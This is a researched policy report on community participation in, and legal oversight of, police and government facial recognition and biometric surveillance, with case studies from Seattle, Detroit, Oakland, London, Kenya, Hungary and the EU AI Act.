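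Sloane and colleagues object that consultation tends to be brief and to depend on experts who are often bad at running it. Some cities require developers to hold participation workshops before approving a building project, but the developers can then ignore what people said. Companies also want to sell a product in many places without repeating the cost of involving people in each one. A vendor that worked closely with residents of one city might advertise its camera as community-designed in fifty others, where the police, the streets and the people on the watchlist are different.

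Birhane and colleagues are worried about co-optation, in which powerful organisations use participation for their own ends. They trace it to British colonial rule in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs and traditional institutions to claim legitimacy they had not earned. Their modern example is Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people who build translation tools for African languages. Members chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas, which puts the project near the top of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could still use the shared data to improve commercial products without supporting the people who collected it, though they do not claim this has happened. They were writing from inside the industry, since six of the seven worked for Google or its AI company DeepMind and Birhane was an intern at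 DeepMind at the time.

A lack of control over the agenda is harder to notice than a broken promise. Interviewees told Delgado and colleagues that people could often discuss how to deploy AI but not whether to deploy it. Bondre, writing for the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute, argues that including more people does not help if nobody questions who gets to participate, "when and on whose terms". A residents' panel could get every camera setting it asked for but be unable to propose spending the money on better lighting instead.

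### The case for a modest say

Researchers who run these projects reasonably reply that participation takes a great deal of time, for participants as well as organisers. One interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean people "literally coming to the office with me" and having no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, but the demand on people's time is a real problem. The 60 hours that the Citizens' Biometrics Council asked of its members would be difficult for anyone with two jobs or small children. Organisers could ask for less time and offer more power by involving people only in the few decisions that matter most to them, such as a system's purpose and its threshold. A commentary in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that participation needs clear targets, such as a specific deployment that public input could change.

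The people who take part may not represent anyone else. Project teams often make this worse by using stand-ins. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing the part of children, actors playing patients, and employees speaking for people of a similar background outside the company. Even open invitations tend to miss the worst-off, who may lack the time, literacy or contacts to take part, as Birhane and colleagues point out. But engineers represent the community even less, so these gaps are a better reason to pay participants and recruit widely than to leave them out. A small group should still have limited authority, so twelve residents who like or dislike a camera should not be able to overrule an elected council by claiming to speak for the community.

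Some choices also require expertise. Interviewees described participants as "bad at coming up with mental models of what they value" and unable to foresee the effects of technical choices. Few residents could usefully choose between two types of neural network, but if somebody explains the figures, they can decide whether catching four more wanted people is worth flagging 45 more innocent ones.

People's views also change as they learn. In a project on allocating resources, participants began by thinking of their own needs and later gave weight to other people's poverty. The researcher compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". This is a good reason to consult people more than once, and to distrust systems that train a model on their preferences once and then let it vote for them.

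One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that a little influence was better than none: "if you get 80% closer to something, that's a win". Two hours might well be worthwhile. If residents persuaded a developer to show officers how often alerts are wrong, fewer people might spend half an hour proving who they are. But Delgado and colleagues warn that token participation can take the place of something better, and a police force could cite the same two hours as evidence that the community had approved the cameras.

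Whether two hours of participation did any good depends partly on what the organisers claim afterwards. Outsiders could check those claims if projects recorded who took part, at what stage, and which decision they influenced and how. Mushkani recommends recording at least this much.

Delgado and colleagues counted what participants could influence, and Mushkani recorded what projects had documented. Neither survey shows whether a little participation is better than none, because neither compared systems built with participation against similar ones built without it, or measured whether participants were better off. Birhane and colleagues think that benefits such as empowerment and social ties are hard to measure, and that cost-benefit analysis may undervalue them. They may be right, but this also makes it hard to check organisers' claims to have produced those benefits.

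### A toolkit made in Seattle

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, a set of guides for people who want to question government technology, is an unusually well-documented example of participatory design in surveillance. University researchers made it in Seattle with the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Council on American-Islamic Relations of Washington, and Densho, which preserves the history of Japanese Americans whom the US government imprisoned during the Second World War. The researchers had found that city officials did not regard any of their surveillance technologies as algorithmic, although several used machine learning, including facial recognition.

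*An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) records how each round of meetings changed the design.

| Date | What the researchers heard | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Partners wanted continuous involvement as well as panels near the end | Partners took part throughout |
| June 2019 | Partners needed support for their own organising | The toolkit was now for activists, where the plan had been to write for officials |
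| July 2019 | The drafts were too technical | Questions about use, such as whether operators learn how accurate a system is |
| August 2019 | Panels of people from heavily surveilled communities found barriers to using it | A shorter toolkit with more about harm |

The changes to the toolkit could not fully satisfy both data scientists, who wanted precise descriptions of machine learning, and community members, who found such descriptions overwhelming. The partners also toned down some of the questions. According to Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021), in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates*, they wanted tough questions that officials could answer rather than ones that would merely stump them. The researchers doubted whether even perfectly accurate facial recognition belonged in a democracy, but they decided that it was not their place to recommend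 a ban and left communities to reach their own conclusions.

An early version of the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit included a face recognition demonstration, which a data science institute had encouraged partly to suit the students on the project. The demonstration compared photographs of celebrities and, according to the UW eScience Institute's *Findings Usability Research on the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit*, showed how setting the threshold too low produces false positives. Katell and colleagues feared that it would suggest accuracy was the goal. The toolkit that the ACLU of Washington (2020) released on 26 May 2020 did not include the demonstration. It had four parts: a flowchart for recognising automated systems, a map of how their components fit together, a worksheet and a questionnaire.

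A month later, the team tested the toolkit with civil rights groups in a one-hour video call. Attendees applied it to three technologies, including Clearview AI's face recognition app, and most found the questionnaire very useful. Two who were campaigning on state legislation said it would inform their work. This evidence is encouraging but thin. The ACLU branch helped pay for the toolkit and ran the session, and three of its staff co-wrote the paper reporting the results. Krafft and colleagues describe what people said that day, but not whether any agency later changed a contract or policy. The toolkit also came out two months after Washington State passed its facial recognition law, too late to help activists with that bill.

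The partners shaped the toolkit, and the researchers paid the activists who sat on its panels. On Arnstein's ladder, the project was a partnership. But the toolkit mainly prepares people to speak when Seattle asks for public comments on a surveillance technology, which is consultation. Residents had much more say over the questionnaire than over the cameras. The team also found no money to translate the materials, although immigrants are among the people it hoped to help.

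### Design justice and the right to refuse

Design justice goes further than most participatory design by asking who benefits from a technology and who is harmed by it, and by putting marginalised people in charge of answering those questions. Sasha Costanza-Chock, whose book *Design Justice* (2020) made the idea widely known, describes the body scanners at US airports. An officer had to press a button for a male or female body, and the machine flagged anything that did not match. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and non-binary, could expect a search whichever button the officer pressed. A trans traveller on the design team could have pointed out the problem before any airport bought a scanner.

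Followers of design justice look for what already works in a community before they design anything new, so they may conclude that nobody should build the system. That conclusion is difficult for a company that makes its money from building things. Sloane and colleagues write that in a corporate setting design justice "can almost be seen as an oxymoron", and they fear that firms will adopt the language without the practice. People within a community also disagree, and putting marginalised people first does not settle whether to install cameras outside a school when one Black mother wants them there to protect her son and another does not.

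Refusing to share data can also be a form of participation. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand took ten days to record and label 300 hours of their language for a project called Te Hiku, enough to build speech recognition. Birhane and colleagues report that the speakers then kept companies from getting the recordings, and insisted that Māori people should build any resulting technology and be its main beneficiaries. The speakers could enforce this because they held the data. A community cannot withhold its faces in the same way, because anyone with a camera can photograph them in public.

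People who do not control the data need another way to say no. Sloane and colleagues include the residents' association at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn apartment complex, among their examples of participation as justice, although its members did not help to design anything. Their landlord wanted to replace their key fobs with facial recognition. More than a hundred tenants formally objected, and in November 2019 the landlord dropped the plan. Because the flats were rent-stabilised, the landlord needed the state's permission to change the locks, which gave the tenants somewhere to send their objections.

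## What changes when communities can block a system?

People scanned by police cameras rarely have a rule like the one that let the Brooklyn tenants object. US campaigners have tried to create one by persuading cities to pass surveillance ordinances, which require public notice and approval from elected officials before police or other agencies acquire surveillance technology.

The Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) campaign began in 2014 with a model law. Campaigners saw a need for it because, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*, police departments have spent hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants on surveillance equipment since the attacks of 11 September 2001, usually without public debate. The digital rights group EFF emphasises that these laws let a community refuse a technology outright. Elected legislators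 make that decision, so residents who want a refusal have to persuade a majority of them.

### From request to annual report

Suppose a police department wants facial recognition cameras. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, describes the usual steps.

1. The department writes an impact report, which describes the system and its risks, and a use policy, which sets rules for officers.
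2. In Oakland, California, a commission of residents examines both documents in public and recommends a decision. Few cities have this step.
3. The elected council votes. Oakland's councillors may approve only if they find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be safe.
4. If the council approves, the department reports every year on how it has used the system.
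5. If the department breaks the rules, residents of some cities can sue. Oakland lets anyone do so.

The biggest difference an ordinance makes is to what happens when nobody acts. A department can no longer buy a system quietly and leave opponents to get somebody to stop it, because it must first win a public vote.

S.T.O.P.'s *New CCOPS on the Beat*, a joint report by a New York privacy group and the law firm Hogan Lovells, counted 15 places with such ordinances in February 2020. By January 2021, at least 25 had some limit on police surveillance or some oversight of it. The ACLU of Wisconsin now counts 26 CCOPS laws, including those in Madison and St. Louis. The counts use different definitions, but the spread has slowed. The United States has around 18,000 police agencies, so nearly all work without such an ordinance. Campaigns continue in Georgia, where the ACLU of Georgia announced a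 march on Atlanta's city hall in November 2026. The federal effort to override state AI laws is unlikely to affect these ordinances because it would exempt governments' own use of AI.

Evidence on whether the laws work is limited. Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report* found significant gains in transparency in "successful" places, which is almost true by definition, and found it too early to tell in many others. It rated New York City's law the weakest. Police there must publish their policies but do not need the council's approval, an arrangement that would count as "informing" on Arnstein's ladder.

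### Bans and the ways around them

Some ordinances let a council refuse individual systems, while others ban a technology in advance. San Francisco's ordinance of May 2019 did both, and the city became the first in the US to forbid its own agencies, including the police, to use facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June and Oakland in July. In September 2020 Portland, Oregon, barred private businesses as well as city agencies from using facial recognition, though for businesses the ban covered only places open to the public.

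Lawmakers later loosened several bans. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, as murders rose, the council let officers request face searches in violent crime cases and required regular reports on the results. In 2023 Politico used those reports to show that nearly all the searches concerned Black suspects and that most had failed to identify anyone. Virginia's legislature barred local police from using the technology without its permission in 2021, and a year later replaced the ban with rules that allowed police to use it.

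Police have also used facial recognition run by others. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that a private camera network called Project NOLA had been sending live facial recognition alerts to New Orleans officers for about two years, although the city's 2022 rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. A year earlier the newspaper had found that police in San Francisco and Austin, both under bans, were asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Because these departments did not have to buy anything, no purchase came before a council.

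In March 2024, San Francisco's voters weakened their own ordinance by passing a measure that lets police use new surveillance equipment for up to a year before seeking approval. That is an awkward result for a movement that wants communities to decide, because here a community voted to loosen the rules. The bans still have some effect even when police find a way round them, because a detective who has to ask another force for help will probably run far fewer searches than one who has the software.

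### Detroit's late vote

Detroit's police acquired facial recognition without any of these steps. In 2017 the city signed a contract with the software company DataWorks Plus without public input. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) reports that the city council did not approve the contract either. Police combined the software with Project Green Light, through which petrol stations, shops and other businesses send them live video.

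Opposition grew in 2019, and that September the civilian board that oversees the police banned facial recognition on live video and limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. The contract came before the council on 29 September 2020, three months after Robert Williams's wrongful arrest became public.

Tawana Petty, an organiser with the Detroit Community Technology Project, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while it was "being banned in predominately white cities". Her comparison was broadly fair. Nearly four in five Detroiters are Black, and most places with bans were mainly white, though San Francisco and Oakland were not.

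The council extended the contract. Councilmember James Tate said victims of crime wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available" to bring about justice. In a city like Detroit most of those victims are Black too, so Petty and Tate were both speaking for Black residents. But Tate's argument depends on how often the software helps. That June the police chief, James Craig, had told a public meeting that software used alone would fail to solve a case 95 to 97% of the time. Craig meant that detectives have to do the rest of the work, as they do with any tip. The figure doesn't show how many of the other 3 to 5% of cases detectives would have solved without the software.

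Organisers then won a 2021 Detroit ordinance, Community Input Over Government Surveillance, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology. It makes an exception for emergencies ("exigent circumstances"). The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council can approve the use in a closed session. Petty objected that repeated extensions could cancel out the policy, and called this "a predictable slippery slope".

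The ordinance came too late to stop the DataWorks contract and did not change how detectives used the results. In February 2023, after a face search, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the Michigan Court of Appeals found that the city had violated the ordinance by not publishing a required report in time before approving contracts for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. Mary Sheffield, who sponsored the ordinance as a councillor, became mayor in January 2026 and now runs the administration that must follow it.

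### Oakland's nine volunteers

In 2013 Oakland planned a federally funded surveillance hub that would have combined facial recognition, gunshot sensors, licence plate readers and more than 700 cameras, some at schools and public housing. Residents and the American Civil Liberties Union objected, and the council limited the project to the port and airport. In January 2016 the council created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers.

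The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes the commission's early successes. At its second meeting, police explained in public for the first time how they used devices that imitate mobile phone masts to locate people, which they had owned since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring a warrant to use them, and the council adopted it. The commission's inquiry into a 2017 immigration raid uncovered a little-known agreement between Oakland's police and the federal immigration agency, which the council then ended. The facial recognition ban followed in 2019.

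The commission can only make recommendations, however, and a long dispute over licence plate readers has tested how much they count. Plate readers identify cars, not bodies, but they go through the same process as a biometric system would. Police had kept scans for two years when their own policy allowed six months, had given the FBI unlimited access, and had carried out no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the missing records.

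Brian Hofer, who chaired the commission, had been asking for some of those records since 2019. The police told him to file a public records request like anybody else. In September 2021 Hofer sued the city, as a private citizen and as head of the campaign group Secure Justice. Government Technology's *Lawsuit Says Oakland, Calif., PD Ignores Surveillance Policy* reports that Hofer cited a 2015 analysis that found heavier scanning in low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The city settled in 2024. By November 2025 Hofer and Secure Justice were back in court, accusing Oakland of repeatedly breaking the settlement, according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025).

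Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, blamed missteps and misunderstandings and did not believe departments were trying to thwart the commission. The police credited the readers with helping in human trafficking cases and leading to the arrest of two murder suspects. Even if both claims were true, the commission could not do its job. It had no lawyer or investigator, and the only official assigned to it was DeVries, who had other duties. Seattle's privacy programme had 18 staff, three of whom worked full-time on that city's ordinance. Commissioner Reem Suleiman asked what use the commission was if it had to judge from inaccurate or incomplete information. Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general with access to police data.

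The commission lost again in 2025. It voted 4–2 against a contract with Flock Safety, a company that sells license-plate readers, and a council committee also rejected it, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). But in December the full council approved the contract 7–1 after a four-hour debate, KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras* reports. The contract was to add 40 cameras to about 300 already in use.

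Eight months later nobody had signed the contract. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a blogger who covers the council guesses that the police are still using the existing cameras under an agreement with the state highway patrol, and that the city may be waiting for the result of the litigation. The same interview cites the annual report that the ordinance requires from the police, according to which the readers captured plates about 638 million times in 2025, or roughly four times a day for every resident. The commission is still short of members, and only five voted at its June 2026 meeting, according to the minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda* (2026).

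KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* reports that elsewhere in California, cities around San Francisco Bay have tightened their rules or ended their contracts with the company under pressure from residents, though San Francisco's mayor supports the cameras. In San Diego, a council committee voted unanimously in October to advance a proposal to cancel the city's Flock contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). An ordinance gives residents a date and a document to organise around, but the outcome seems to depend more on how many turn up and what their councillors think about crime.

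### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena attribute the difference between Detroit and Oakland to the way public agencies keep records. They studied 22 documents from the two cities and from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. They build on the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society to administer it. An agency that has to prove it consulted people records what fits its forms, such as attendance, numbers of meetings and comments sorted by theme. Its forms have no place for a demand not to use the system at all, or for testimony about a long history of harm. The agency therefore records only input that cannot constrain it, which Pandey and Saxena call the "legibility trap".

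They examined how each document presents community members, what words it uses for their contributions, how it justifies the decision, where it mentions the community, and what it leaves out that people said elsewhere. For example, Allegheny County's FAQ calls community engagement "a priority" and counts six project meetings, but does not report what anyone said at them. The participants named in an evaluation were mostly professionals such as caseworkers, advocacy groups and a judge. None of the documents mentions any participants from the families that the software scores.

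In Oakland, by contrast, the law requires the commission to complete its review before the council can decide. Pandey and Saxena use this case to identify four conditions under which participation can constrain an agency. The table compares these conditions with what happened to the plate readers.

| Condition | Oakland's law | The plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| A binding "no", written into law before any consultation | The council must approve each technology | The council overrode the commission's objections |
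| An oversight body outside the agency | The commission is independent of the police | It had no staff of its own and relied on police for records |
| The agency has to prove its case | Benefits must outweigh costs | Use continued while records were missing |
| Yearly accountability | An annual report to the council | Reports for 2019 and 2020 reached the commission in August 2021 |

Pandey and Saxena acknowledge much of this and call Oakland a "partial escape". They argue that the trap moved from whether officials would acknowledge opposition to whether they would obey the law. They advise campaigners to seek power that does not depend on an agency's goodwill, such as ordinance language, rights to records and conditions on purchases. The Norwegian unions that pioneered participatory design had this kind of power.

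Pandey and Saxena argue that the Detroit council turned Petty's claim about racism into a mere preference, which it could outweigh with the preferences of crime victims. A simpler reading is that Tate may have understood the claim and disagreed, and the text of a meeting is not enough to determine which reading is right. Petty's objection did get into the record, in a radio station's report of the meeting that is one of the 22 documents. Participation in Detroit also had some effect, though Pandey and Saxena's account implies otherwise, since the 2019 limits on live video came after public opposition. The emergency exception does not distinguish Detroit from Oakland, because they note that Oakland's ordinance has one too.

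The study covers three places in one country, all with organised opposition. Both researchers coded every document and settled their differences by discussion, but they published no reliability statistics, which would show how often they agreed before discussion. They argue that interpretive research should not depend on such figures, though they recommend them for future work. The lack of statistics matters because many of the disagreements were about what counted as missing from a document, and the theory is based on what is missing. Oakland also had advantages that no ordinance provides, including commissioners who worked in technology and a local group with legal expertise.

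Pandey and Saxena also claim that speaking repeatedly without getting an answer damages people's sense that they can act politically. Their evidence is that Petty, after years of organising, said she was "beyond exhausted". One person's exhaustion is a reason to study the question, but a survey of people who testify at such hearings would test the claim better.

### A landlord who needed permission

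In 2018, the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn applied to the state housing agency to install facial recognition. Legal aid lawyers filed the tenants' objection in May 2019, and the landlord withdrew the application six months later, without the tenants having to persuade a council.

The tenants got everything they asked for, but the agency never ruled on the application, so the result set no precedent for other buildings. The case helped put the subject on the political agenda. In 2021 New York City passed a law that requires landlords to get tenants' consent before collecting biometric data for entry systems. The law does not ban these systems, and a person who badly needs a flat may not feel free to refuse.

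### What courts have stopped

Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police after the force's cameras scanned him twice in Cardiff, once while he was Christmas shopping and once at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force had acted unlawfully. Its rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Its data protection assessment was inadequate, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate.

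The fault was mainly in the rules, so South Wales Police could fix it by writing better ones, and by 2023 the force was using the cameras again. The ruling on bias may have had the most lasting effect. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test their software on different groups.

The Metropolitan Police could draw on the Bridges judgment when Shaun Thompson took them to court. In February 2024, the cameras near London Bridge had matched Thompson, a Black community worker, to an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's policy left officers too much discretion. Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner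 of Police for the Metropolis*.

The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) gives the court's reasons. The policy allows the cameras only at crime hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It sets criteria for watchlists, and senior officers must assess whether each deployment is proportionate. *AI and Policing*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, points out that the force knew exactly what had troubled the Court of Appeal in Bridges and could draft its policy accordingly.

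The defeat was narrower than it sounds. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had neglected its equality duty, so the judges did not decide either point. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges considered the risk of racial discrimination "no more than faintly asserted" (quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). They also refused to admit an expert's reports on how much of London the policy would cover, because the reports did not bear on the legal question. Many Londoners would want to know whether hotspots take in most of the city, but a court that reviews only the legality of a policy is poorly placed to answer that.

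Thompson and Carlo won some concessions without a judgment in their favour. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, the force reviewed its earlier policy after they sued and accepted that parts of it were not "clearly expressed". Its September 2024 policy dropped broad watchlist categories such as the "associates" of wanted people. The police also paid Thompson a settlement. He is seeking to appeal.

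The Met has expanded its use of live facial recognition since the ruling. Foot (2026) reports in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* that the force announced in June that it would put dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year. The government's case for the Croydon pilot left out how many people passed the cameras. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) puts the number at more than 470,000, or about 2,700 for each of the 173 arrests. The trial of handheld face scans, which Privacy International (2026) says will last six months, followed in November.

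### A settlement in Detroit and an identity card in Kenya

Robert Williams got further than either British claimant in changing what officers do with a match. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to change its rules. Police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or put a person in a photo line-up because of one without independent evidence. They also had to review every case since 2017 in which they had used the software to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until 2028. After that, Detroit could loosen the rules unless the council has written them into law. The settlement did not limit how many searches the police can run, and Williams could bargain for it only after he had been wrongly arrested.

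In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum went to court over Huduma Namba, a single national identity database, before it was fully in use. The government collected fingerprints and photographs from more than 30 million people for the database in 2019. Nubians, whose ancestors came to Kenya as soldiers in the British colonial army, had long faced extra vetting when they applied for identity papers. They feared that a compulsory digital identity would shut out anyone whose papers officials had refused or delayed.

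In January 2020 the High Court ruled that the government could not collect DNA or the location of people's homes for the database, and could proceed with the rest only under comprehensive regulations. The government went ahead and issued cards. In October 2021, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, another High Court judge ruled the rollout invalid because officials had not first carried out a data protection impact assessment.

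The project ended with the change of government in 2022, and the new administration introduced its own digital identity, Maisha Namba, in 2023. The High Court suspended that scheme in December and let it resume in February 2024. Kenyan litigants have repeatedly won delays and better procedure, but the Nubian Rights Forum had wanted more than that in the original case. The judges accepted that people without documents risked exclusion, but treated this as a reason for clear regulations rather than for stopping the system.

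## Which groups does the law protect, and which does it leave out?

Kenya's judges relied on regulations to protect people without documents. Other countries' laws also protect particular groups from biometric systems, but they differ in whom they bind and who can enforce them. Several of the strictest apply to companies but not governments.

### Illinois, Texas and the missing gait

Ovalle and colleagues examined American law from the perspective of queer people, who can lose a job, a home or their safety if someone reveals their sexuality or gender history. They found no comprehensive federal law on the biometric data that companies hold. People can sue over the disclosure of private facts, but courts developed those claims for cases like a recording device hidden in a bedroom. Those claims don't cover a company inferring gender from the movements of millions of phones, and LGBTQ plaintiffs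 often lose even strong cases.

Illinois has the strongest state law. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written consent, before it takes a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of the iris, hand or face. It may not sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or deliberately, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any further harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim over its photo-tagging software.

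In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union and community organisations for Latina women, sex workers and survivors of sexual violence also used the law to sue Clearview AI. The people these organisations served had reason to fear that a stranger could identify them from a photograph. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses in the United States, and to stop selling it to Illinois police for five years. In 2024 the Illinois legislature limited each person to a single payment, because a court had counted every scan as a separate violation.

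Texas protects an almost identical list of data, but only its attorney general can sue. Public enforcement can be effective, as in 2024, when Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, more than twice Facebook's Illinois settlement. But trans Texans have to rely on an official who may be unsympathetic. In 2022 the attorney general's office asked the state's licensing agency for data on people who had changed the sex on their driving licences.

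The Illinois and Texas laws don't include gait among the biometric identifiers they cover. California's privacy law does, but it lets people sue only over data breaches. None of the three would let phone owners sue over an app that guesses their gender from their walk. The Illinois law also exempts state and local government, so workers can use it to sue a private employer over a fingerprint clock, but people can't use it to sue the Chicago police over a wrong match.

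US protection against discrimination has weakened since Ovalle and colleagues wrote in 2023. The Supreme Court's 2020 ruling that firing someone for being gay or trans is sex discrimination still stands, but it concerns employment. Ovalle and colleagues also recorded promises by federal agencies to act against discriminatory AI, but President Trump has since ordered agencies to recognise only two sexes. In April 2025 he told them to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, which concern practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others. Those cases are the usual way to challenge a biased algorithm, because few companies intend their systems to misread trans people's faces.

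### Does the European ban cover gender identity?

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender or gender identity. A company may therefore sell software that labels every shopper male or female, but not software that claims to pick out gay men from photographs.

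Other parts of the Act probably cover that second product. The Act treats biometric systems that sort people by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk, and sex is a protected attribute in EU discrimination law. The recitals, which explain how to read the law, also mention sex as one basis for biometric categorisation. If gender recognition software is high-risk, its makers would have to test and document it once the delayed rules apply in December 2027. Whoever uses it must also tell people that software is classifying them, which an advertising screen could do with a small notice.

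The AI Act's ban is harder to apply to a system built to detect trans people, because it doesn't name gender identity. A court would have to treat being trans as a matter of sex life or sexual orientation, which it is not. The EU's general data protection law doesn't name gender identity either, but Ovalle and colleagues note that it protects details such as gender reassignment as sensitive data. It also covers health data, which the ban does not.

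Data protection law has done more for trans people. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Iranian trans man whom Hungary had accepted as a refugee but registered as a woman. The court held that authorities must correct an inaccurate gender entry and may not demand proof of surgery. Accurate records matter in identity checks because an official who sees a mismatch between a person and their papers may suspect fraud.

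Anyone can complain to a national regulator about a breach of the AI Act, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. Each country also decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies. Both limits matter most when people need protection from the government itself.

### Hungary and the Pride marches

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Marchers risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500, according to bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament*. Organisers faced up to a year in prison. Police could previously use the technology only for petty offences punishable by detention. The new law allowed its use for every petty offence, including jaywalking, and parliament passed it in one day without public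 scrutiny, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*.

The AI Act might not have stopped Hungarian police from using facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* describes a power to use live recognition. The Act would forbid this, because its exception for suspects covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. But Civic Space Watch describes searches of video footage from protests, which the Act's ban on live recognition does not cover. The rule against untargeted searches with no link to a crime would be relevant, but it does not apply until December 2027. An EU directive already allowed police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, but Hungary's own regulator was the first body responsible for enforcing it.

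More than 100,000 people defied the ban in Budapest that June, according to the Washington Blade, and the police announced in July that they would not act against participants. Marchers in smaller cities had less protection from the size of their crowds, and the government threatened to prosecute anyone who joined the later march in Pécs.

A court ruling and an election changed the law, which the protest had not done. In April 2026 the Court of Justice found that Hungary's 2021 law against "promoting" homosexuality to children, the basis for the Pride ban, broke EU law. The same month, Péter Magyar's conservative Tisza party won two thirds of the seats in parliament. In May, police approved the 2026 Budapest march. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBTQ passages, as Ellerton (2026) reports in *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*. Magyar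 had avoided the subject during the campaign.

That vote changed the Child Protection Act, but the facial recognition power came from amendments to three other laws, on assemblies, petty offences and facial recognition. Goodlede's *Hungarian parliament scraps Orbán's anti-LGBTQ measures*, a summary of a BBC report, notes that other restrictions from Orbán's time remain. The police now have much weaker grounds for banning a Pride march. But unless parliament has separately repealed the 2025 amendments, the police can still use facial recognition to identify a climate protester who blocks a pavement.

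### Migrants in the European Union

The AI Act's protections are weaker at the border. Its ban on live identification applies to places open to the public, and the recitals exclude border control areas from that category, as Greece had wanted. Emotion recognition, which the Act bans at work and in schools, remains legal at borders. Most other systems for identifying migrants count as high-risk, but authorities list them in a non-public part of the EU's register. Governments can also drop the requirement for two people to confirm an identification if they consider it disproportionate.

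The EU's own migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act. One of them, Eurodac, holds asylum seekers' fingerprints and, since June 2026, images of their faces. The minimum age for collecting both is six, down from 14 for fingerprints. The EU justifies this partly as protection, since a record can help to trace a child who goes missing or is trafficked. But a six-year-old cannot refuse, and governments can also use the record to help send the family back to the country where they first arrived.

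### Britain's expanding watchlist

British immigration officers began using live facial recognition with a narrow aim, which the Home Office widened twice in a year.

| Date | People the cameras could look for | Places |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | People returning in breach of a deportation order | Ports |
| February 2026 | Also people wanted on a warrant for an immigration crime | Ports |
| October 2026 | Also people in administrative cases, such as visa overstayers | Transport hubs and public events under consideration |

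The first trials took place at Holyhead, where ferries arrive from Ireland. The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force* reports that officers scanned 7,512 faces over six days in November 2025, which produced two alerts and one arrest. *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026) reports that they made three arrests in nine days of trials.

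Under the October policy's safeguards, officers may not act on an automated alert alone and must justify each watchlist, according to the Dispute Index. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with POC at ports* reports that the original rules limited false alerts to 1 in 1,000 faces. Holyhead's rate was far below this limit, but at a station with 100,000 passengers a day, the same limit would allow up to 100 innocent people to be flagged daily.

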